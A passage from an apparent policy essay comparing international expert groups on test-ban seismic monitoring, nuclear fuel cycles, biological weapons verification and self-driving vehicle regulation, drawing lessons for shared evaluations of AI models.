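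The experts took much longer to agree on what the test had shown than to run it. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) progress report, they were still redrafting their account in March 1986, fifteen months after the stations had finished. In discussing the group's future, some delegations considered its work "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others replied that such matters were outside its technical responsibilities. The progress report doesn't name the delegations, but the dispute recalls the Soviet demand in 1958 that technical agreement should oblige governments to stop testing.

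In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador to the conference, Victor Israelyan, suggested that the system should make more use of waveforms. Until then the Soviet Union and its allies had preferred to move in small steps. Israelyan gave technical reasons, saying that digital recording and better communications would make the exchange much more effective. But those developments had been under way for years, and the experts had recommended digital stations since 1978. Ringdal and colleagues connect the change to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, and the timing fits. Soviet experts also began to attend workshops outside Geneva again after staying away for many years.

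The group finished its report on the 1984 test that summer and began redesigning the system. Its fifth report, in March 1989, set out a network that would quickly send both waveforms and measurements to the data centres. Each country would supply its data through an officially authorised national centre, and the stations would have to meet agreed technical standards.

The redesign also drew on NORSAR's new NORESS array in Norway. A seismic array is a group of seismometers whose signals a computer adds together, with small time delays so that waves from one direction reinforce each other while much of the background noise cancels. NORESS had 25 sites in an area a few kilometres across and could estimate the position of a fairly close earthquake or explosion by itself, which had previously taken several stations surrounding the source. NORSAR demonstrated the array to 84 participants from 41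 countries in June 1985, and Norway proposed the design for the global network. The US defence research agency ARPA had paid NORSAR's costs for the project.

Meanwhile the United States and the Soviet Union held a joint test. A treaty they had signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected that Soviet explosions exceeded the limit. In 1988 each country set off a calibration explosion at its own test site while the other measured the yield with instruments it had brought. The two explosions had similar yields, but the magnitudes measured at NORESS were 5.1 for Nevada and 6.9 for Kazakhstan. Young, active rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older rock under the Soviet site transmits it well. Anyone who applied the Nevada relation between magnitude and yield to the Soviet tests would have greatly overestimated their yields.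 Ringdal and colleagues report that the argument over yields then ended.

### What went wrong in 1991

The second worldwide trial covered 42 days of data between 22 April and 9 June 1991. It involved 34 countries and 60 stations, 12 of them arrays, and a centre in Canberra joined the three that had taken part in 1984. This time 27 countries sent waveforms as well as measurements, and the centres received more than 80,000 waveform segments.

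The Conference on Disarmament (1991) openly reported problems in the preliminary results it published that August. About 20% of the 65,000 detections arrived after the deadline. The centres found no matching event for more than half of all detections, partly because stations were reporting many small local disturbances. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and rock bursts. The final bulletins were generally a day or two late on a seven-day schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late. Even the larger earthquakes appeared scattered around the Earth's plate boundaries instead of along them, so the seismologists would have to re-evaluate the bulletins.

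The four centres used shared data and common procedures, and compared their lists of events every day. Yet only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had appeared on all four lists, and about 60% on at least three. Late data and unanswered requests may explain some of the difference, but the experts could not fully explain it that August.

The group completed its report on the test in March 1992, and the next design had a single data centre. This removed the need to reconcile four sets of results, but Moscow and Washington would no longer each run an international centre. Access to the data made that easier to accept, since any government could have its own seismologists check the centre's work.

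The new centre also needed better software to match detections to events. The older method started from a guess about where an event had happened and searched for combinations of detections that fitted. Ringdal and Kværna had developed an alternative, Generalized Beamforming, in 1989. It lays a grid over the Earth, with 2,562 points in the first global version, and tests each point as a possible source. The program declares an event when enough stations have detected signals that fit a common origin there. The praise for this method in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* comes from its inventors, but the American contractor that built the new centre did adopt it.

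### A prototype alongside the treaty talks

The third trial was a working prototype of the whole system. Primary stations sent data continuously to one centre in Arlington, which could request more data from auxiliary stations to locate an event precisely. The trial ran continuously from 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000, when the permanent centre in Vienna took over, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

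| | 1984 test | 1991 test | 1995–2000 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra | Arlington |
| Data exchanged | Measurements only | Measurements and waveform segments | Continuous data from primary stations, and data on request from auxiliary ones |

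The prototype centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year. Console counted 99,212 events in its bulletins.

In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament decided to negotiate a comprehensive ban, and the talks began the following year. The negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, instructed the committee to take the group's work into account. Members of the group presented their plan for the prototype in March 1994, nine months before it started running. The negotiators saw that they could transfer the data centre to the future treaty organisation and save a lot of money, so they took up the design before the third trial had tested it. The trials of 1984 and 1991 had already covered many of its components.

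A committee of technical experts under the British scientist Peter Marshall, with many members from the seismic group, then chose the stations. It took most of the 50 primary stations from the prototype network. The seismic group proposed 128 auxiliary stations, and the final list had 120. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* defines the monitoring system in an annex that lists the stations, so the experts' choices went almost directly into the treaty text. The organisers later changed the prototype network to match the one in the treaty (Baadshaug and Mykkeltveit, 1997).

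States still bargained over the selection of stations, despite two decades of joint technical work. China wanted an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, which Russia refused. Norway offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also record sound waves arriving through the ocean, and both sides accepted. In January 1996 Russia objected that the network would monitor its test site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American site in Nevada. The five nuclear powers agreed to add a primary array about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site and another in Kazakhstan, near China. They downgraded two other stations to keep the total at 50.

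The treaty added three networks, with 80 stations to collect radioactive particles and gases, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 to detect sound in the oceans. As in the seismic network, stations around the world sent data to a common centre, which made the data available to every member. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most advanced of the four, largely because of the group's work. Countries had shared much less experience of the other three techniques, so Marshall's committee first had to establish what each could do.

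Under the treaty, the data centre locates events and can pick out those that do not look natural, but governments judge for themselves whether an event was an explosion. The seismic group had also left this question to governments while making progress on nearly everything else. The question had divided the scientists in 1959, and in 1991 the group still had not addressed how to identify the source of a signal, although the word "identify" had been in its full title for fifteen years. The drawback of leaving the judgement to governments is that a country without its own seismologists may find it hard to interpret the data.

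### Good organisation or good timing

Leading members of the group later attributed its success to how governments had set it up, with long mandates, freedom to choose its own leaders and organise its own work, and a formal link to diplomats. Above all, they credited scientific institutes in many countries for putting large resources into it.

The long mandate is the most convincing of these reasons. If the group had dissolved after its first report in 1978, it would have left a system that relied on telex and sent waveforms only on request. Its recommendation for a full-scale trial might have had no effect, since even a partial trial took place only six years later. The group also corrected its design twice in response to new technology and trial results, which the 1958 experts had no chance to do.

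The importance of the choice of leaders is harder to judge. The group had only two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedish, and Ringdal and colleagues describe a high degree of trust by the end. But Fisk and Fedorov led both the 1958 and 1959 meetings, and the 1959 meeting still failed.

Many countries paid for their own stations and staff, and some helped others to take part. But the United States paid by far the most for the final trial, including for many of the communication links, and it had financed much of the research in Norway. Without one rich and interested government, the group might have produced the same reports but been unable to build the same prototype.

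The rival explanation is that the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union accepted the wider use of waveforms only after its leadership changed. It stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. A year later, the conference agreed to negotiate a test ban. The group's reports did not cause these decisions. Ringdal and colleagues partly credit the political climate of the 1990s for the third trial's success.

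Even so, the political change does not explain why a workable design was ready. The experts agreed on the outline of stations, data links and international centres in 1978, and a centre in Moscow took part in the 1984 test, before Gorbachev came to power. The other monitoring techniques are a rough comparison, because they benefited from the same political change but had no similar expert group. Three of them entered the treaty anyway, so worldwide trials were evidently not essential for adoption, though their designers started with much less shared knowledge. The negotiators left out satellites, which no broad international test had covered, although the high cost of a dedicated system also counted against them.

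The timing of the agreement on a ban probably depended on the political change, but the group's work determined how much of the verification system was ready by then. The 1991 trial may be the most useful precedent for AI evaluations, because the government AI institutes also struggle to get matching results in their joint tests.

### A working system and a treaty not in force

The group held its 45th and last session in August 1996 and delivered a final report on what the third trial meant for the treaty's seismic network. According to the Conference on Disarmament, the group was ready to meet again in 1997 if asked. By then, India and Iran opposed the final treaty text, and the negotiating committee could act only by consensus. India objected that the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and disliked the conditions for entry into force. It also refused to have monitoring stations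 on its territory listed, although Indian experts had taken part in the seismic group since its first session.

Supporters of the treaty bypassed the conference. Australia put the same text before the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, and the assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

The treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can hold it up. These states were all members of the conference and had nuclear reactors when the negotiations ended. Eight ratifications were missing in November 2021, when Ringdal and colleagues finished their manuscript. The United States has not ratified the treaty, which its Senate rejected in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine.

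A preparatory commission in Vienna, financed by the signatories, operates the network anyway. The network detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But seismic data alone may not settle whether a suspicious event was nuclear. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site in such cases, but only after it enters into force.

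## The nuclear fuel study of 1977 to 1980 and the biological weapons study of 1992 to 1993

The seismic experts had twenty years, while the nuclear fuel and biological weapons groups had only about two years each. Both of the shorter studies produced agreed reports, but governments did very little with them.

### The quarrel over plutonium

A reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium, which stays mixed into the highly radioactive spent fuel. Reprocessing separates out that plutonium chemically. A country can then use the plutonium to make bombs or to fuel ordinary reactors or fast breeders, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Japan and much of western Europe had little uranium of their own and saw reprocessing as a way to depend less on imports. The United States had come to see reprocessing as a danger, and in April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely for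 commercial use at home.

Carter also proposed an international study of alternative fuel cycles. A fuel cycle is the chain of steps from mining uranium to disposing of the waste. A summit of Western leaders in London accepted the idea "in principle" that May, according to the European Commission's report to the member governments, *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980). A conference in Washington wrote the mandate in October.

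According to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, the participants agreed on a technical study, not a negotiation. Governments would receive the results "for their consideration", and taking part would not commit them to anything. In the mandate, they also agreed to respect each country's existing fuel policies and contracts, so a government building a reprocessing plant could continue while the experts worked. These mild terms made it easy to join. Forty countries attended the Washington conference, and 66 had taken part by the end, along with five international organisations.

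Eight working groups divided up the subject:

| Working group | Countries in the chair |
|---|---|
| Supply of uranium and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| Enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| Long-term assurances of supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| Reprocessing and plutonium | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| Spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
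| Waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Countries volunteered to chair the groups, and some chose groups that matched their interests. Japan and Britain, which both had reprocessing plants, led the group on reprocessing. The United States helped lead the group examining the alternatives Carter hoped for. The 22 co-chairmen formed a coordinating committee under Abram Chayes, an American law professor.

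Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) technical work for the study, counts 134 working group meetings and about 25,000 pages of reports. Donnelly (1980), in *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy*, counts 61 meetings and 519 experts from 46 countries. The lower meeting count may leave out subgroup meetings, and the country count may leave out countries that joined without sending experts to the working groups. In February 1980 a final conference in Vienna received the reports, declared the study finished and dissolved the groups.

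### How both sides used the fuel report

The experts concluded that no fuel cycle was cheapest everywhere. Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money. Using it in fast breeders could save considerably more, but only if the breeders became cheap enough to build and fuel. The experts also found that countries could store spent fuel safely and that disposing of it without reprocessing looked realistic.

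The case for breeder reactors depended on uranium becoming scarce, which in turn depended on how fast nuclear power grew. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) gives the study's projection for 2000 as 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries. The projection was based partly on governments' own estimates. The US Department of Energy expected 550 to 750 gigawatts. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts worldwide.

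The experts also examined technical ways of making plutonium harder to misuse. These included "spiking" the fuel with radioactive material so that a thief could not handle it safely, and processing plutonium and uranium together so that pure plutonium never existed. The experts concluded that such measures would do a lot to prevent theft but little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, presumably because a government that owns the plant can undo them. They considered international safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA carries out, more important than technical measures, and institutional arrangements such as joint ownership of plants potentially more useful. These conclusions gave little support to Carter's hope of finding a safer fuel cycle.

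The European Commission told its member governments that the study had largely confirmed the European Community's position of keeping open the option to recycle plutonium, and that the American attempt to find radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to succeed. Meanwhile, Edward Hanrahan warned the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that people were misusing the study to claim that the United States now agreed with reprocessing. He drafted a reply for them, stressing that storage was safe, that disposal without reprocessing was realistic and that recycling in ordinary reactors would save little. He also quoted Ambassador Smith, who had told the Vienna conference that the United States could still "prudently defer" a commitment to a plutonium economy.

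Neither side had to distort the report. Both documents summarise the same passage on economics, including the small benefit in ordinary reactors and the possibly large one in breeders. A country that imported its uranium and planned to build breeders could reasonably stress the benefit in breeders, while a country with plenty of uranium could stress how small the benefit was in ordinary reactors. To choose between them, the experts would have had to weigh energy security against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the mandate left that to governments.

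The final communiqué noted with satisfaction that no working group had recorded a dissent, but added that members did not necessarily agree with every word. The participants also credited the study with reducing their differences, and the European Commission thought that it had made the debate less emotional. However, the Commission did not expect easy agreement on what to do next, and it still feared that individual governments would interrupt nuclear trade. Talks continued at the IAEA after the study on storing plutonium and spent fuel under international control, but governments never set up either scheme.

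### A weapons ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no formal system for checking compliance. A country that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

Compliance is difficult to check because the ban depends on purpose. A country may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines or medical research but not for weapons, and the same equipment serves both. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, points out that a few kilograms of an agent could kill thousands of people and that a single room might be enough to produce it. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation in the later negotiations and defended his government's position, but few people on any side disputed that compliance was hard to check.

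At the convention's review conference in September 1991, the United States blocked a proposal to negotiate a verification system because it believed no international system could work. It agreed instead to a group of government experts, which became known as VEREX and, like the fuel study, began as a substitute for a decision.

Under the mandate reproduced in the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), the experts were "to identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint". They were to look for measures that could determine whether a country was developing, producing or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons designed to use them. Any party to the convention could take part. The group had to adopt its report by consensus, preferably before the end of 1993, so one government could weaken it. But a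 simple majority of the parties could then call a conference to consider the report, even if that government objected.

The group met in Geneva for four two-week sessions. It listed possible measures in spring 1992, examined them that winter, evaluated them in May and June 1993, and finished its report that September.

### Twenty-one measures and six criteria

The experts listed measures without judging their usefulness. The final list had 12 measures that inspectors could use without entering a site and nine for use on site.

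| Where | Measures |
|---|---|
| Off site | Monitoring publications; monitoring legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing information between countries; exchange visits; declarations; surveillance by satellite, by aircraft and from the ground; sampling near a site; observing a site from outside; auditing records |
| On site | Exchange visits; interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination of staff; continuous monitoring by instruments; continuous monitoring by personnel |

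The mandate set six criteria. Three concerned effectiveness: the amount and quality of the information, the ability to tell banned from permitted work, and the ability to resolve doubts about compliance. The other three covered the technology and staff needed; the financial, legal, safety and organisational consequences; and the effect on legitimate research, industry and commercial secrets.

Continuous monitoring by instruments shows how the method worked. Inspectors would leave sensors and cameras in a laboratory or factory to record what was happening in its main equipment, stores or test areas. Roque Monteleone-Neto of Brazil led the evaluation, which judged the measure as follows:

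| Criterion | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Data on known agents, production processes, waste, and water and electricity use | Mostly indirect evidence, and too much data unless inspectors are selective |
| Telling banned from permitted work | May detect an agent of concern if a specific test for it exists | May miss unknown agents, and is unlikely to reveal the purpose of equipment with two uses |
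| Resolving doubts | None listed | No instrument could identify a violation by itself |
| Technology and staff | Many monitors and cameras already on sale | No device to sample and identify every agent on the spot, and equipment needs regular maintenance |
| Cost, law, safety and organisation | An agreement with each facility could set the terms | Possibly high costs, conflicts with constitutional limits on searches, and a risk of contaminating a batch |
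| Legitimate work and secrets | Might stimulate research on sensors | Could disrupt work and expose intellectual property |

The evaluation concluded that continuous monitoring might be important on "very special occasions", alongside other measures. It gave no overall score, and the mandate did not define a pass mark, so nobody could say whether the measure had succeeded.

The seismologists of 1958 could put numbers on their disagreements, but the biological experts had little basis for doing so. In their evaluation of aircraft surveillance, they priced a computer workstation at 25,000 to 35,000 Canadian dollars but described the chance of detecting a violation only as "low".

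### What combinations could add

Every measure had weaknesses, so the experts also considered using several together. They thought it impractical to assess every combination and chose five examples. One combined declarations, shared information, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. Another was entirely on-site and combined interviews, visual inspection, equipment identification, auditing and sampling.

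The experts assumed that a combination of measures would have all the strengths and weaknesses of its parts, and looked for effects beyond that sum. For example, a country is unlikely to declare a weapons plant, so its declaration proves little alone. But if other information reveals a large facility that the country left out, the omission is suspicious. The experts mentioned declarations more often than any other measure as useful in combination with others. Among the on-site measures, they chose on-site inspection most often.

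The biological weapons experts agreed that no single measure could reliably separate banned from permitted work. Some combinations of measures could improve the chances, although others could make the weaknesses worse. The experts considered that "some of the potential verification measures" would strengthen the convention. They did not propose a system because their mandate did not ask for one.

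The group also left a basic technical problem unsolved. Many of the measures would require an agreed list of dangerous agents and some idea of what quantities were suspicious, and the experts found such lists difficult to draw up. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", which is harsh but fair if the question was whether verification would work. The report was quite thorough, though, on what inspectors might try and what could go wrong.

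### Six and a half years of negotiation

American policy changed before the report was finished. Ward writes that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought even an imperfect system could deter violations by making biological work more open. A special conference considered the experts' report in September 1994 and set up a new group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the convention, known as the protocol.

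The special conference also worked by consensus, so the negotiating mandate included something each side wanted. Western countries wanted measures to check compliance. Russia asked for definitions of terms and "objective criteria". Developing countries wanted help with peaceful biology, and some hoped to remove Western export controls on biological equipment.

Talks began in 1995. Russia proposed fixed quantities of each agent below which a laboratory would be presumed compliant. VEREX had left the question of quantities open, but Ward suspects that Russia wanted to protect an illegal weapons programme. Western governments disagreed about how closely to copy the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and so did officials in Washington.

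By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages, full of brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, offered a 218-page compromise. Under it, countries would declare their most relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and there would be procedures for clarifying doubts and investigating suspected violations.

### Why the United States refused

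On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text, "even with changes". In his statement, reproduced in the International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), he argued that inspections would find very little and would endanger legitimate secrets.

Mahley's first argument was that no list of relevant facilities could stay complete, because the United States alone had thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, that were capable of work relevant to the convention. Countries would declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would then visit a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries unlikely to have weapons programmes. The chemical convention could rely on declarations because the main ingredients of chemical weapons required a limited number of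 recognisable plants, but biological weapons had no equivalent. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information.

The second argument was that inspectors might learn trade secrets by accident. A company's production capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. The draft allowed companies to hide such details, but Mahley doubted that they could hide enough, since inspectors might infer the rest. A company that hid a great deal could also look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government might exploit the suspicion.

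Defence laboratories had a similar problem. The United States had the largest declared programme for defending against biological weapons, and a full description of it might help an attacker. But if the rules required less detail, a country with a secret weapons programme could use the same exemptions.

Mahley's objections to the compliance measures had come up before. The VEREX experts had listed commercial secrecy among their criteria and reported that the issue needed more work. They had also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This evidence was useful but limited, because friendly inspectors are a poor test of what a rival might infer.

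Governments and AI developers could object to shared evaluations on the same grounds, since outside testers may learn about a model's design or safeguards. A commission could test this objection by having testers from a distrusted country examine a model under agreed restrictions. The developer could then check what they had learned. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk in their joint test of 1988.

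### The replies

In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) answered Mahley's statement section by section. They argued that the declarations would be far from random because the negotiators had chosen facilities for their relevance. Mahley counted every facility that someone could conceivably misuse, while the draft concentrated on those that mattered most.

They also compared the planned visits with chemical inspections. If countries declared 2,500 biological facilities worldwide, inspectors would visit about 90 of them, or 3.6%, at random each year. For 2000, the chemical inspectorate planned to visit 8% of the plants in one category of dual-use chemicals and only 0.1% of the much larger category of general organic chemical plants. The chemical convention did not require countries to declare every capable plant either.

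These figures weaken the complaint that visits would be too rare, but not the claim that an inspector might learn little after arriving, which VEREX's own evaluations partly support. Pearson and colleagues replied that the protocol was meant to build confidence through openness, and that the United States had accepted this aim in 1994. They also thought that a country planning to build weapons would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure. That is plausible, but it partly supports Mahley's point that most visits would take place in countries with nothing to hide. The system would then be useful largely because countries that refused to join would come under suspicion.

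It is less clear whether the protocol would have survived without the American refusal. Pearson and colleagues report that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, an official close to the talks said only the United States did not support it. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" it.

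Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had asked to go back to the old, bracketed draft, and Russia still wanted its definitions. Any one of them could have blocked agreement. Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, but the objections he lists were real, and states that supported the text as a basis for negotiation might not have accepted it. Because the United States refused, nobody found out how many of the other objections were bargaining positions.

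The European Union conceded that the group could no longer "do business as usual", as the Acronym Institute reported. The negotiators stopped work that August.

### Different reasons for failure

The fuel study could not have settled the dispute over plutonium, because the participants had agreed in advance that no government would have to change its policy. It delayed the dispute for two years, which suited both sides. Washington hoped the experts would find alternatives to plutonium, and the countries that wanted plutonium could continue their programmes in the meantime.

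VEREX's experts established that several measures would help verify the ban on biological weapons, but that none was sufficient alone. They could not establish how much confidence governments needed. The American administrations of 1991, the mid-1990s and 2001 all doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban. Clinton's officials thought that partial verification was worth having, while those before and after them did not. More research on sensors would probably not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about how much uncertainty a government would accept and still consider inspection worth the burden.

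An AI commission could easily repeat either failure. If its mandate protects every existing national policy, each government can cite the parts of the report it likes. If the commission asks only whether a test is useful, the answer will almost always be "to some extent". It would do better to ask how often the test misses a dangerous ability and how often it raises a false alarm. Governments would still have to say what error rates they could accept, preferably before they knew which country's models would fail.

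### The convention's current talks on verification

The parties to the biological convention did not return to formal work on verification until 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's seven subjects include compliance and verification, and it works by consensus, like the UN groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's August meeting day by day. On the second day the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced that delegates had formally agreed on 90.6% of the draft report. That figure overstates how close they were to finishing, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Meyer had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in any new bodies. The United States raised questions about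 the words "legally-binding" in the discussion of verification. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions.

The draft would create a permanent mechanism for advice on science and technology, which could help the convention keep up with changes in biology. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. Delegates had already agreed that the scientists giving advice should act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They still disagreed about whether the scientists should report every year or only to the review conferences held every five years.

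The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is due to go to a review conference in 2027.

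## How expert groups agreed a test method for driverless vehicles

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that carmakers fear other countries will refuse a self-driving vehicle built for one market. Their governments therefore had a commercial reason to agree on testing, unlike the governments discussing biological weapons. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that let a vehicle drive itself. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 vehicle treaty, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 vehicle treaty. Both use the same basic method for checking that a system is safe.

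This is the clearest case of governments turning an international test method for AI-driven systems into law, though they haven't quite finished. Countries can object to the UN Regulation until the end of January 2027, and the other text isn't binding until countries write it into their own rules. The experts were a commission only in a loose sense, because the permanent forum they worked in could extend their deadlines.

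### From two expert groups to one

WP.29 belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the United States, China, Japan and other countries outside Europe take part. In June 2018 it gained a working party on automated and connected vehicles, called GRVA. A year later WP.29 adopted terms of reference for two expert groups under GRVA. The group on functional requirements, FRAV, would define what an automated system must be able to do, and the group on validation methods, VMAD, how to check it. *IWG on FRAV* (Chen, 2021) describes this as a division between pass/fail requirements and test procedures. *IWG on VMAD* (Onoda, 2021) lists VMAD's four subgroups as scenarios, simulation, audit and monitoring, and physical tests on tracks and roads.

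*Proposal for Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedures*, a forum paper republished on the website GlobalAutoRegs, describes complaints in early 2019 that VMAD's draft mandate was too vague about objectives and timing. FRAV decided at its first meeting not to limit itself to particular vehicle types or speeds. More than 100 experts were taking part by February 2020, according to the *FRAV status report* (2020), also on GlobalAutoRegs. They argued about vocabulary and discouraged the word "autonomous" as misleading.

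VMAD, the group working on tests, seems to have moved faster than FRAV, the group working on requirements. Both sent guidelines to WP.29 in March 2022. The American representative said that FRAV's text was not mature enough to become an official document, although the United States co-chaired FRAV. GRVA reviewed VMAD's guidelines in May 2022, while FRAV presented its own to WP.29 only in November 2023.

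The two groups then spent four sessions merging their work. They built a matrix that linked each safety requirement to the kinds of test that could check it. The merged guidelines were due in June 2024, and WP.29 endorsed them that November. By then a joint group was drafting the regulations.

| Group | Task | Countries in the chair | Deadline and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAV, from 2019 | What a system must be able to do | China, Germany, United States | Merged guidelines due June 2024, endorsed November 2024 |
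| VMAD, from 2019 | How to check it | Canada, Japan, Netherlands | Same |
| Joint group, from 2024 | Draft both regulations | Canada, China, European Commission, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | Due mid-2026, adopted June 2026, mandate then extended by three years |

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) counts 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the joint group's last two years. China and the United States had co-chaired FRAV since 2019 and kept working together in the joint group. Britain joined the leadership when the joint group began, and later worked with China as liaison between the group and a new series of workshops on applying the rules. Canada hosted the first leadership meeting, and Japan presented the text for the final vote. The European Commission had already used the groups' ideas in a 2022 EU law.

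Industry did much of the administrative work. The joint group's four secretaries came from SAE International (an engineering society that publishes standards), a Japanese vehicle standards centre, and the American and international carmakers' associations. This gave the governments access to people who knew the technology, but also put companies with a stake in the rules close to the drafting.

### Seven parts of one method

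A manufacturer must show that its system can do all the driving within its "operational design domain", the conditions the system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems that let a driver look away from the road until the system signals for help, as well as more automated ones. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

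The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and controlling them throughout the product's life. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The safety case makes claims, backs them with evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. An authority or other assessor audits the management system, reviews the safety case, and may run its own tests. Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor it and report serious events, with the help of a data recorder in each vehicle.

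An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A vehicle is driving down a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h when a child steps out from behind a parked van, 20 metres ahead. The distance $d$ that the vehicle needs to stop depends on its speed $v$, the reaction time $t$ and the braking deceleration $a$:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the brakes slow the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second, the automated system reacts in half a second, and a human reacts in one second.

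| Driver | Speed | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the child at about 11 km/h |
| Human | 50 km/h | 27.7 m | Hits the child at about 37 km/h |
| System | 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Stops with room to spare |
| Human | 40 km/h | 19.9 m | Just stops |

The manufacturer first has to include this scenario in its safety case, because a child behind a van is reasonably foreseeable. It might claim that the vehicle avoids the collision wherever a careful driver would, and argue that it does so by slowing down when parked vehicles block its view. Simulation can test the claim thousands of times with different distances, speeds, lighting and weather. A track test with a dummy checks a few of those cases with real brakes and sensors, and shows whether the simulation was realistic. A road test can't safely use a real child, so it would check whether the vehicle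 slows down near parked vans.

The assessor then looks for gaps. It might ask why the company simulated vans but not buses, or repeat the track test at a new distance. If one of the vehicles later injures a child, the manufacturer has to report it, and the recorder should show when the system detected the child and when it braked. That evidence goes back into the safety case and may show that the case was wrong.

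The table also shows a weakness in the human benchmark. At 50 km/h, the system does much better than a human at the same speed but worse than a careful human who had slowed to 40. Whether it passes depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

### Why the experts did not set a pass mark

Regulators have traditionally tested vehicles on tracks and test benches against fixed criteria. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) argues that this is not enough for automated vehicles, partly because they contain so many safety-related electronic systems and nobody can test every combination before a vehicle goes on sale. According to its preamble, the EU's 2022 rule requires manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents because the systems are so complex. A fixed list of tests would also tempt companies to build vehicles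 that do well on those tests but badly in other situations, much as AI developers can train models on benchmark questions.

A single pass mark would also have to suit very different products. A self-driving lorry on a motorway faces different dangers from a self-driving taxi in a city centre. A safety case lets each manufacturer concentrate on the situations its own vehicle will meet.

Another, less flattering reason was that nobody knew where to set the pass mark. In its comments to the American regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, quotes the regulator's admission that the data and methods for such standards "do not yet exist". The forum's guidance leaves manufacturers largely free to choose how to interpret the human benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each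 manufacturer should explain how it interprets "competent and careful", and no approach is considered better than the others.

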